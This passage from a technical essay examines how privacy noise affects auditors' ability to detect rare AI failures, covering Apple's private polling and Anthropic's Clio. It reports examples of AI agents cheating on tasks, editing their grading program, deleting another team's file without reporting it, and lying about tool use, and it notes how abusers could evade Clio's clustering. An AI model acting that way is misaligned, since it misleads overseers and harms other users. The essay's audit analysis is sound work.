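which for a million runs is about 960 at ε = 1, 138 at ε = 4 and 50 at ε = 6. An estimate of 100 failures with an error of 960 is worthless. At ε = 6 the 100 failures are two standard deviations above zero, which is suggestive, and they reach three at about ε = 6.8. By then e^ε is about 900, so the formal guarantee for each run is weak.

Even when the total number of failures starts to be detectable, individual reports remain poor evidence. At ε = 6 the auditor receives about 2,570 reports of failure, of which 100 are real. If the auditor persuaded the customers to open every run reported as a failure, 96 per cent of those runs would have nothing wrong with them. That is still far fewer runs to check than a million, which is one reason to prefer a weak local guarantee to a strong one if a follow-up is possible.

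The error grows when the auditor also wants to know what kind of failure occurred. Suppose each run ends either in success or in one of 100 types of failure, which makes k = 101 possible answers. With generalised randomised response, the method that Mishra and colleagues applied to grid cells, the estimate for one rare type has a standard deviation of

√(n × (e^ε + k − 2)) / (e^ε − 1).

The estimate of the total also gets worse, by a factor of √(k − 1), which is 10 here, because far more successful runs are now reported as failures of some type.

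| Standard deviation, in failures, for a million runs | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, total | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Local, total, from a yes/no answer | 960 | 138 | 50 |
| Local, total, when each run also reports a type | 9,600 | 1,380 | 500 |
| Local, one type out of 100 | 5,900 | 230 | 56 |

Other encodings give smaller errors at small ε. If each computer sends a separately randomised yes or no for every type, the error for one type can be as low as about 1,900 at ε = 1, however long the list is. A type with five failures still can't be detected with either method.

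### How many runs it takes to see one failure in 10,000

The same formulas give a detection limit. Failures count as detectable here if their expected number is at least three times the standard deviation of the noise. If there were no failures, the published figure would reach that threshold less than 1 per cent of the time.

With a failure rate r, the expected number of failures in n runs is rn. Central noise has the same size however large n is, so the condition is rn ≥ 3√2/ε. For r = 1/10,000 and ε = 1, that gives about 42,000 runs. Local noise grows with the square root of n, and the condition becomes

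n ≥ 9e^ε / (r² × (e^ε − 1)²),

or about 830 million runs. The local method needs almost 20,000 times as much data to establish the same fact. Because r appears squared, the gap widens as failures get rarer. At 1 in 100,000 the central method needs about 420,000 runs and the local method 83 billion.

Both figures are minimums because they ignore random variation in the number of failures. A set of 42,000 runs would contain 4.2 failures on average, but it could easily contain 2 or 7, and the published count would fall below the threshold about half the time. Roughly 100,000 runs would make detection fairly reliable.

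Some of those runs would be needed even without privacy protection. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that a behaviour must have a true rate of about 0.003 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. By the same rule, an auditor working without noise needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Central noise at ε = 1 therefore raises the number of runs by a small multiple.

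### Twenty types of five

Suppose the 100 failures fall into 20 types with five cases each. In one type the agent deletes another team's files, and in another it edits the program that grades it.

If the auditor and the company agreed on a list of failure types beforehand, central noise at ε = 1 leaves most of this visible. Each run belongs to at most one type, so the whole table uses the same privacy budget as a single count, and each entry gets noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. A count of five is 3.5 standard deviations above zero. If the list also includes 80 types that never occurred, each has about a 0.3 per cent chance of showing a count of 5 or more, so about one table in four will contain at least one false alarm.

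A minimum group size of 50 has the opposite effect. The company can publish the exact total of 100 failures, but it can't publish a count for any of the 20 types because each has fewer than 50 cases. To bring each type up to 50, the company would have to run the test ten million times. It could also merge the types into two broad groups of 50, but a group called "tampering" might mix the deletion of a customer's database with a harmless edit to a log file.

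In this example the cruder rule destroys more than the mathematical guarantee does. That changes if nobody drew up the list beforehand. When an AI model or a reviewer discovers the types by reading the runs, the mere appearance of a type in the table shows that some run belonged to it. A private release must then leave out any type whose noised count is below a threshold, set so high that a type with only one case passes with probability δ at most. The threshold is

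1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε,

which at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0000001 comes to about 16. A type with five cases would pass about once in 180,000 attempts.

An auditor probably cares most about failures that nobody listed, since the company has presumably already looked for the listed ones. For unlisted failures, central noise with a modest privacy budget is nearly as destructive as a minimum size, and no choice of list can help.

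### Taking a sample first

A data holder can get a smaller ε without adding more noise by using only a random sample of the records. Suppose each run enters the sample with probability q, and the holder then applies a mechanism that satisfies ε₀-differential privacy to the sample. With probability 1 − q a particular run plays no part at all. With probability q it does, and then it can make an output at most e^ε₀ times as likely. Averaged over the two cases the factor is at most 1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1), so the guarantee for the whole procedure is

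ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)).

This effect is called amplification by subsampling. A 1 per cent sample reduces ε₀ = 1 to ε = 0.017, and ε₀ = 4 to ε = 0.43. The smart-meter paper got this adjustment wrong. The smaller ε holds only as long as nobody learns which runs were in the sample. Auditors often like to draw their own samples so that the company can't choose flattering ones. An auditor who does so knows which runs were sampled, so the guarantee for those runs against that auditor is still ε₀.

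Sampling alone will usually hide a rare type of failure. The chance that a 1 per cent sample misses all five cases of a type is 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent. On average the sample contains one failure, which leaves 19 of the 20 types unseen, and 37 per cent of the time it contains none. A 10 per cent sample still misses a given type 59 per cent of the time.

Sampling also makes the estimate of the total less accurate. To reach ε = 0.04 with a 1 per cent sample, the company can use ε₀ = 1.63 on the sample, which adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.87. But it must multiply the result by 100 to estimate the full count, which raises the noise to 87, and random sampling adds an error of about 100. The combined standard deviation is about 130, compared with 35 for a full count at the same ε.

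Sampling is useful when there are too many records to read, or when a method runs many times on different small batches, as in AI training. Google's system for summarising chatbot conversations combines sampling with a size cut-off, so rare failures can appear in the summaries only if they are sampled and numerous enough to meet the cut-off.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

Real rates are often higher than 1 in 10,000, and populations can be far larger than a million. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplies the first rate by chief executive Sam Altman's claim of 800 million weekly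 users to get about 560,000 people.

OpenAI does not mention adding noise, and it holds the conversations in any case. But if each user's phone had classified the week's conversations and answered through randomised response at ε = 1, the standard deviation for 800 million users would be about 27,000. With that many users, even this strong local guarantee would leave the estimate of 560,000 right to within about 10 per cent, and the estimate of 1.2 million for suicidal planning right to within about 5 per cent.

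The advantage disappears once the auditor asks about a smaller group. At ε = 1, detecting a rate of 0.07 per cent in one country takes at least 17 million users there under local noise, compared with about 6,000 under central noise.

OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania is 0.01 per cent of messages, not users, which is the same rate as in the constructed release. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, the 830 million reports that the local method needs would arrive in about eight hours. However, the privacy guarantee would cover only a single message, and someone in a crisis may send hundreds.

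Misclassification is also a larger source of error in such figures than privacy noise. OpenAI cautions that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement matter a great deal, and its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, more than the 560,000 in the estimate and about 30 times the local noise. In the constructed release, a grading program with the same error rate would report 1,000 false failures alongside the 100 real ones.

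A wrong flag acts much like randomised response, except that the designers of a privacy mechanism know its error rate exactly and can correct for it. Nobody knows the classifier's error rate until someone reads a sample of the conversations, which an auditor who sees only noised totals can't do. Even readers disagree with each other. Clinicians who rated the model's responses for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

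The published rates also measure how many users were in distress, not how often the model responded badly to them. OpenAI reports that an update reduced undesired responses by 65 per cent in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms, but it does not give the original rate. An auditor checking the safeguard would need the cases where a user was in distress and the model responded badly, which are rarer than either one alone.

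### Cheating rates in a small test

Safety tests usually involve far fewer records. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

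*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and 0.8 per cent would be a single run. A score of 1.1 per cent isn't possible with 125 runs, so there must have been more. Even at 1,000 runs, Astra would have cheated in about eight.

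Astra's cheating rate is 80 times the failure rate in the constructed release, but noise hides it more easily because the noise is added to the number of cases, and Astra has fewer of them. With 1,000 runs and ε = 1, central noise would give a count of 8 with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is tolerable. With 125 runs, there would be only one case, fewer than the standard deviation of the noise. Local noise with 1,000 runs would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, would still be clearly separate from the leaders, but Astra and Neon would be hard to tell apart.

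Small tests are imprecise before anyone adds noise. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Central noise at ε = 1 would hardly widen that interval if there were 1,000 runs. But an automated run may involve no person, so it is unclear what the noise would protect.

How an auditor would interpret a cheating rate also depends on the cases behind it. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A rate of 0.8 or 8.0 per cent doesn't show whether the other cases were like this one.

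In one of Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests, by contrast, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. If the organisers wanted to hide everything any one person did, and capped each person's contribution at 1,000 successes, the noise added centrally at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, less than 1 per cent of the total. They could therefore publish the overall success rate with strong protection for every participant, but an attack that only a handful of people discovered would disappear from any table of methods.

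### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

An auditor who can run the model does not have to rely on the developer's counts, but ordinary testing is slow when failures are rare. Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes about a million samples to measure a rate near 1 in 100,000 reliably, and nearly all of those samples show nothing of interest. In 2026, several groups published ways to reduce the number of samples needed.

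Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much testing a single answer per request can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training, without trying to get around that training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

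To estimate such probabilities without 10,000 tries, they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, and drew answers from that version. They gave each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully.

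Angell and colleagues report that this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Agreement with brute force is weak evidence at probabilities that low, because their check used 10,000 samples per request, in which they would expect only one harmful answer.

Liu and colleagues use the original model throughout. They start many responses at once and pause them at intervals to copy the ones that seem to be heading for a harmful result and drop some of the others, reweighting the responses so that the estimate stays correct on average. On Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples, the average estimate was 14 to 26 per cent off for three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for Angell and colleagues' method. The reference for the worst case was based on about 25 harmful answers, so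 it was uncertain by about 20 per cent.

The gain over direct sampling was modest at very low rates. In a test with a small story-writing model and a true rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the better versions were about twice as efficient. Their estimates, averaged over 40 repetitions, came within a few per cent of the true rate, but a single estimate was typically off by more than the true rate itself.

These methods need access to the inside of the model, which developers seldom give to outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works through the ordinary customer interface, and limits its claims of accuracy to rates that direct sampling could check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. An auditor also needs to know what the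 model did, which a precise probability does not explain. Samples from the auditor's own test provide both an estimate of the probability and a record of what the model did, and they need no noise because they contain no user's data.

The weakness of such tests is that they start from prompts the tester chose. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small test sets to the scale of a real deployment, suggests building those sets from past usage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) took a similar approach. It removed the old model's last response from real conversations and had the new model write another. It used about 1.3 million conversations across several versions and tracked 20 types of bad behaviour. The typical prediction differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5, and some errors were roughly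 ten times larger. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Privacy noise would add little to errors of that size. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, mention at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would then appear 20 times, and central noise at ε = 1 would change that count by about 7 per cent. However, if a response could count under all 20 types, the noise on each count would have to be 20 times larger, with a standard deviation of 28, which would hide the 20 cases. Counting each response only under its most serious type avoids the extra noise.

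Outsiders cannot normally use those conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for behaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, than for other types. An auditor can therefore get a usable rate for ordinary chat failures without private data, but WildChat is a poor substitute for the developer's own records when studying agents, whose failures are often more worrying.

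### Reporting again for every model

An auditor can learn little from a single report about whether a developer's models are getting safer, so they will want the same figures for each new version. In the constructed release, if the unit of privacy is one run, the extra reports in theory add no privacy loss, because each version gets a million new runs and no run appears in two reports.

Privacy loss still adds up across model versions when their test data comes from the same people. The same users keep talking to the chatbot, the same red-teamers attack each model, and a developer may replay old conversations through a new model. If the privacy guarantee covers a person, each report that includes their data uses more of that person's privacy budget.

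Suppose the company sets a total of ε = 1 for all reports and divides it equally among them, and suppose for simplicity that each person contributes only one run per version. With m versions, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1.4 × m. At a threshold of three standard deviations, a failure type with five cases stops being detectable when there are two versions, and the total of 100 failures stops being detectable when there are 24.

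This is a realistic prospect, since Gray Swan has 78 model reports and lists three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If the privacy budget is split across 78 reports, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 110, which is larger than the number of failures. With normally distributed noise and a more careful method of adding up the privacy losses, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of reports. For a δ of 0.0000001 it is about 51, and 100 failures are still hard to make out.

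Protecting secret test questions raises the same difficulty. Gray Swan keeps its questions private and has run the cheating test on 20 models. If each question accounted for five runs per model, hiding any one question across all 20 models with a guarantee of ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of 141 runs to each model's count. In a test of 1,000 runs, that is 14 percentage points, about twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

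The definition of failure can also change after testing, and the auditor will then want the old runs scored again. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening their definition after sampling. Most versions of their method could reuse the old samples with errors of a few per cent, while two rival methods underestimated the widest category by about 60 per cent. A company that kept its raw runs could rescore them too, but each new count would use some of the privacy budget.

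The holder can instead renew the budget for every version, as LinkedIn does for its marketers every month. Each report then stays accurate, but after 78 reports the guarantee for someone who contributed to all of them has weakened to ε = 78 by simple addition. A holder with a fixed total budget has to decide in advance how much to reserve for unforeseen questions. If the failure count jumps from 100 to 300 in the twentieth version, the auditor will want several further breakdowns at once, and the holder will have budget for them only if it made the first nineteen reports noisier.

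## Apple's noisy polling of user prompts

Apple uses local differential privacy to find out what people type into its AI features. It intends the noise to hide rare records, and promises a "mathematical guarantee" that it will not discover unique or rare prompts. The same kind of noise can hide 100 failures among a million test runs. Apple described the system in its post *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, which MacRumors covered in *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* on 14 April 2025.

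### Polling for fragments

The polling began with Genmoji, a feature that draws a custom emoji from a typed description. Apple wants to know which descriptions are popular so it can test its models on typical requests, including ones that combine several things, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". It polls only users who have agreed to share usage reports, which Apple calls Device Analytics.

Apple polls these devices at random, asking whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. A device may send a true answer or a random one, which names a different fragment or reports no match. Apple sets the chance of a random answer so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. The replies carry no IP address and no identifier that could link them to an Apple account.

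Apple has not published the algorithm, but its earlier work shows how a server can build whole phrases from fragments. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a system that finds newly typed words. It relies on any part of a popular word being at least as popular as the word itself. After someone types "Despacito", their phone sends a noised version of the word, a noised fragment such as "sp", and the fragment's position. Before adding noise, the phone tags the fragment with a small number computed from the whole word. The server joins popular fragments with matching tags into candidate words, then estimates how many people typed each one.

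*Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* (Chadha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works from the start of the word instead. In each round, the server sends out a list of popular beginnings, and each device finds one of its own words that matches the list and reports a slightly longer beginning of it, with noise. A device with no match sends a noised blank. The server keeps only beginnings whose estimated count exceeds a set multiple of the noise. Most of the team worked at Apple, but Apple has not said whether Genmoji uses this method.

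Apple's figure of "hundreds" is plausible for local noise. With a million devices at ε = 4, the budget Apple has published for ordinary emoji, the noise in the count for a yes/no question has a standard deviation of about 138 users. A fragment needs about 400 users to reach three standard deviations above zero. But if the server checks ten million candidate fragments, about 13,000 that nobody typed would pass that threshold by chance. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations, or about 700 users, would reduce that to about three.

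A trusted holder of the raw prompts could set a much lower threshold. If it added noise centrally at ε = 1, it could safely publish a newly discovered group of roughly 16 people or more. Much of the difference between 16 and several hundred comes from adding noise on every phone.

### Synthetic messages for longer texts

Fragments work for short prompts but not for whole emails, which Apple wants to learn about in order to improve features such as summaries. For these, Apple uses a second method:

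1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, without using any real emails. One might be an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
2. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices that have opted in.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of the user's recent emails and finds the closest synthetic one.
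4. The device reports its choice under differential privacy, so Apple learns which synthetic messages devices chose most often, but not what any one device chose.
5. Apple uses the winning messages as training or test data, or writes variations on them, such as an invitation to play soccer, and runs another round.

The procedure closely resembles Private Evolution. In the version that *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) analyses, each real record counts as a vote for the synthetic record nearest to it. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts and uses them to choose the next generation of synthetic records. *POPri* (2025) describes how researchers have also run such votes across users' own devices.

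Voting for the nearest message can hide misuse. A device votes for the closest candidate even if none is close, and Apple describes no "none of these" option for emails. If someone has written a blackmail threat and the synthetic set contains no threats, the device may vote for an ordinary payment reminder, slightly raising the count of payment reminders.

The meaning of a guarantee about rare text is also less clear for emails than for Genmoji. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, point out that differential privacy does not stop a synthetic text from landing close to some user's unusual message. They propose an additional rule that the output must, with high probability, stay away from the area around every infrequent text, defined as one with fewer than a set number of texts within a given distance of it. They found that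 a standard Private Evolution method does not automatically satisfy this rule.

On four datasets, Bao and colleagues' method produced synthetic text about as useful as text from the best method that relies on a trusted holder. They mention that user texts could reveal, among other things, failures of deployed systems. But a new kind of failure usually starts out rare, and their rule would steer the synthetic data away from it.

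### From Google's browser to Apple's budgets

Google used randomised response on people's computers before Apple did. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) described a system that Google had already deployed on a limited scale in its Chrome browser. One purpose, close to that of a safety audit, was to measure how often malicious software changed people's settings, for instance to send their searches to a fraudulent site.

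The main difficulty was asking the same question repeatedly, because fresh noise averages out over many reports and exposes the true answer. RAPPOR therefore adds noise twice. The computer randomises its true answer once, stores the result and always uses it in place of the truth. It then randomises the stored answer again for each report, to stop anyone using it to track the computer. An attacker with unlimited reports can recover the stored answer but still can't be sure of the true one. The protection weakens if the true answer keeps changing in a predictable way.

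RAPPOR also lets analysts check old reports for new strings. Each computer encodes its answer as a pattern of bits before adding noise. An analyst who later learns the address of a fraudulent site can look for its pattern in reports Google has already collected. This causes no further loss of privacy. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how common a newly discovered attack was last month, if enough people had used it.

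Apple announced its own system in 2016 without publishing its budgets. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by taking apart the software and changing its configuration files to see what happened. Each item sent to Apple had an ε of only 1 or 2, but the system allowed several items a day:

| Use | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
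|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

In practice, the permitted privacy loss totaled 6 a day on the Mac version Tang and colleagues studied, which did not yet report app links, and 14 a day on iOS 10.1.1, which allowed one new word a day. The budget renewed every day, and any unused part carried over. By simple addition, a year at the full rate permits a privacy loss of 5,840, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues found that the daily allowance had risen by at least 29. Apple disputed many of the study's points, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. The article also cites Google's figures for Chrome, which are an ε of 2 in most cases and a lifetime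 ceiling of 8 to 9.

Apple later published its own figures in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which gives ε = 4 for emoji (one report a day) and for websites that drain the battery (two a day). Apple still sets no lifetime limit on the accumulating privacy loss. Its answer is that it attaches no identifier to the reports, so nobody can collect one person's reports over time.

In *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack on users who each preferred one of six emoji skin tones and sent one report a day with Apple's settings. An attacker who knew roughly how popular each emoji was guessed the preferred tone correctly for 29 per cent of users after a week and 64 per cent after six months, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. After three months, the attacker made no mistakes on the 5 per cent of users it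 was most confident about.

The attack fails if Apple really discards the link between reports. Gadotti and colleagues reply that users who trust Apple to do that hardly need the noise, because Apple could collect the true answers and remove the names. That argument is weaker for prompts than for emoji, since a prompt can itself contain a name.

Apple also found that relying on local noise revealed "only the most prominent signal" when it wanted to learn what people photograph at popular places, according to its *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*. It switched to a design where each phone adds less noise and splits its report into two encrypted shares for two separate servers. Either share alone is meaningless, and the servers release only totals over a minimum number of devices. Apple used groups of 150,000 and obtained frequencies for 4.5 million combinations of place and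 subject. Apple's statement that it cannot see any single device's reply about Genmoji would fit this design, but the company does not say that Genmoji uses it.

Apple has published neither ε nor the number of devices it polls for its AI features. In its 2025 post, Apple said it planned to extend the polling to Image Playground, Image Wand, Memories Creation, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Its privacy statement of 14 September 2026, *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, confirms that Apple may still collect trends from users who opt in about the content its AI features process, but gives no parameters. Outsiders therefore cannot check the threshold of hundreds that Apple claims unless someone reverse-engineers the new software, as Tang and colleagues did with the old.

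### One common misuse and one rare one

Suppose a million devices take part at ε = 4 and Apple shares everything it learns with a safety auditor. A racist caricature has spread as a joke, and 5,000 people have typed the same phrase to get a Genmoji of it. Thirty people have found a wording that gets past an image feature's filter and produces sexual pictures of their colleagues.

The auditor will learn about the caricature because the phrase easily passes the threshold, and the estimate will usually be within about 270 of the true 5,000. The poll covers only what people typed, so it does not show how often the model complied. The auditor can find that out by entering the phrase many times and checking the results. Identifying common phrases to test is a strength of Apple's method, and it resembles how the company itself uses popular prompts.

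The noise hides the other 30 people, since 30 is about a fifth of its standard deviation. Knowing the wording in advance and asking Apple to poll for it would not help the auditor much. To make 30 users stand out among a million, Apple would have to raise ε to about 10, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. At that setting about 45 devices would send a yes by chance, so two in five of the devices that sent a yes would belong to people who had used the wording. Apple could then no longer say that it does not discover rare prompts.

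Polling can also miss a misuse that many people take part in, because it detects shared wording. People who want pictures of different colleagues will type different names and descriptions, so even 5,000 of them might share no fragment that reveals the misuse. Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but only if one of the synthetic messages resembles the misuse.

Chadha and colleagues tested a technique that could help an auditor find somewhat rarer prompts. They ran their search a second time, giving devices a list of the words already found so that they would report others. This uncovered more words even when both runs shared one privacy budget. However, in one experiment with words from 1.6 million Reddit users, 35 per cent of the entries on the resulting list were errors caused by the noise. An auditor would therefore have to verify any alarming phrase on such a list.

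The poll may miss the people who matter most to an auditor. Someone who uses an image tool to harass a colleague can opt out by switching off Device Analytics.

### The case for never collecting the prompts

A strong argument for Apple's design is that text the company never collects can't be leaked or stolen from its servers, or obtained from them by a court. Erlingsson and colleagues made a similar point about RAPPOR, which avoids creating a database of respondents that someone might break into. Central differential privacy depends on such a database. For people who describe an illness or a divorce to a writing tool, keeping that text off a company's servers may matter more than the value of ε.

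Outsiders can also check more of a local system than of a central one. Software on the user's own device adds the noise, and Apple lets users view the reports their devices send. Apple has said that it originally chose local noise partly so that researchers could verify its claims by reverse-engineering the code.

Apple once planned a system that would have looked for rare misuse. AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence training seems to be based on controversial technology* compares the new polling to the company's abandoned scheme for detecting child abuse images. That scheme would have compared digital fingerprints of users' photos with those of known abuse images, and matches beyond a threshold could have led to human review. Such a system can find a single offender, but only by making people's own devices report on them. It would also miss any image not already on the list, just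 as a list of known ways around a model's safeguards would miss a new one.

The argument that relies on Apple never holding the text applies only to these polls. Some requests go to Apple's servers because they need a larger model than the device can run, though Apple states that it does not store them and cannot read them. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that with iOS 27, released in September 2026, Apple began asking users for permission to train on their conversations with its Siri assistant. Apple presumably holds the conversations of users who agree, so a thief, a court or an auditor could in principle obtain them.

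## Anthropic's Clio and Google's Urania

Anthropic and Google store their users' chatbot conversations on their servers, so they can study the conversations with methods that Apple's design rules out. Each company built a system in which an AI model reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups. Anthropic's Clio protects users with instructions to the model and minimum group sizes, while Google's Urania uses central differential privacy. Both systems leave rare conversations out of these descriptions, for partly different reasons.

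### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool for discovering uses of Claude that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
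2. Clio converts each answer into an embedding and sorts the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among them and assigns each one to its nearest centre. The embeddings around one centre form a cluster.
3. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of 50 answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. This model also has instructions to omit private information.
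5. Another model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the ones that score 1 or 2.
6. A model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations cost about $49 to process, so expense is no obstacle to using Clio in an audit. They keep the number of clusters secret because an abuser who knew it could work out how much coordinated traffic to send without it forming its own cluster. Without that number, an outside auditor can't work out how small a pattern Clio can detect.

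### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To measure accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94 per cent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, Clio's accuracy was 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material and part to overlap between the categories.

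Each topic in these tests had about 1,000 conversations, so the scores give little idea of how Clio would handle a behaviour that appears five times. A manual check of 200 real conversations is more encouraging for an auditor. Reviewers judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. The main error was omitting some requests from long conversations, but the model usually kept the more harmful ones.

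To test privacy, the team ran 5,000 real conversations through the system and used an automated checker to look for details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. The checker found such details in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the first summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. It had earlier classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly. The team had made the examples that should fail by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions, so this earlier test covered accidental leaks but not deliberate attacks.

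### Finding misuse with the protections off

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. Only a small number of authorised people have this access, and they may also read conversations that the company has flagged for breaking its rules.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three discoveries made this way. In the first, many automated accounts in a spam network were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. In the second, automated accounts were using one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. All three involved heavy, repetitive traffic, the kind of pattern clustering finds most easily.

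Staff can also filter the conversations before clustering them. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to American politics and voting, and Clio clustered only those. A subject that is rare in overall traffic becomes common enough in the filtered sample to form clusters. Anthropic did the same in October 2024 with conversations in which Claude operated a computer, a new ability at the time.

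Anthropic's team also used Clio for something close to an audit of a safeguard, the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The team compared the classifiers' decisions with a separate score from Claude for how concerning each conversation was. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 between cluster averages. Where they disagreed, the team found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In one cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31 per cent of conversations.

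An outside auditor could make this comparison from a noised table, since the comparison needs only two averages for each cluster. The auditor could not tell from the table, however, whether the classifier or the score was right.

Clio has trouble with rare events even with its privacy protections off, so those protections are only part of the reason that rare failures disappear. It puts an unusual conversation in the nearest cluster, and the cluster's description reflects the majority. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and give a single case of extreme misuse as an example. They also warn that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

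### What outsiders receive

Anthropic has used Clio, with the protections on, to publish broad facts about how people use Claude. In a sample of a million conversations from October 2024, over 10 per cent were about developing web and mobile applications. The company later ran the tool on more than four million conversations to find out which economic tasks people bring to Claude. The three outside studies of 2026 used the same protections, but Anthropic's account of them does not give the minimum number of users or conversations per cluster. In its own research on ChatGPT use, OpenAI reports only results that combine at least 100 users.

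Before releasing the 2026 results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, but plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies. That will better protect small groups of users, but it will also remove more of the small clusters in which a new kind of misuse would first appear.

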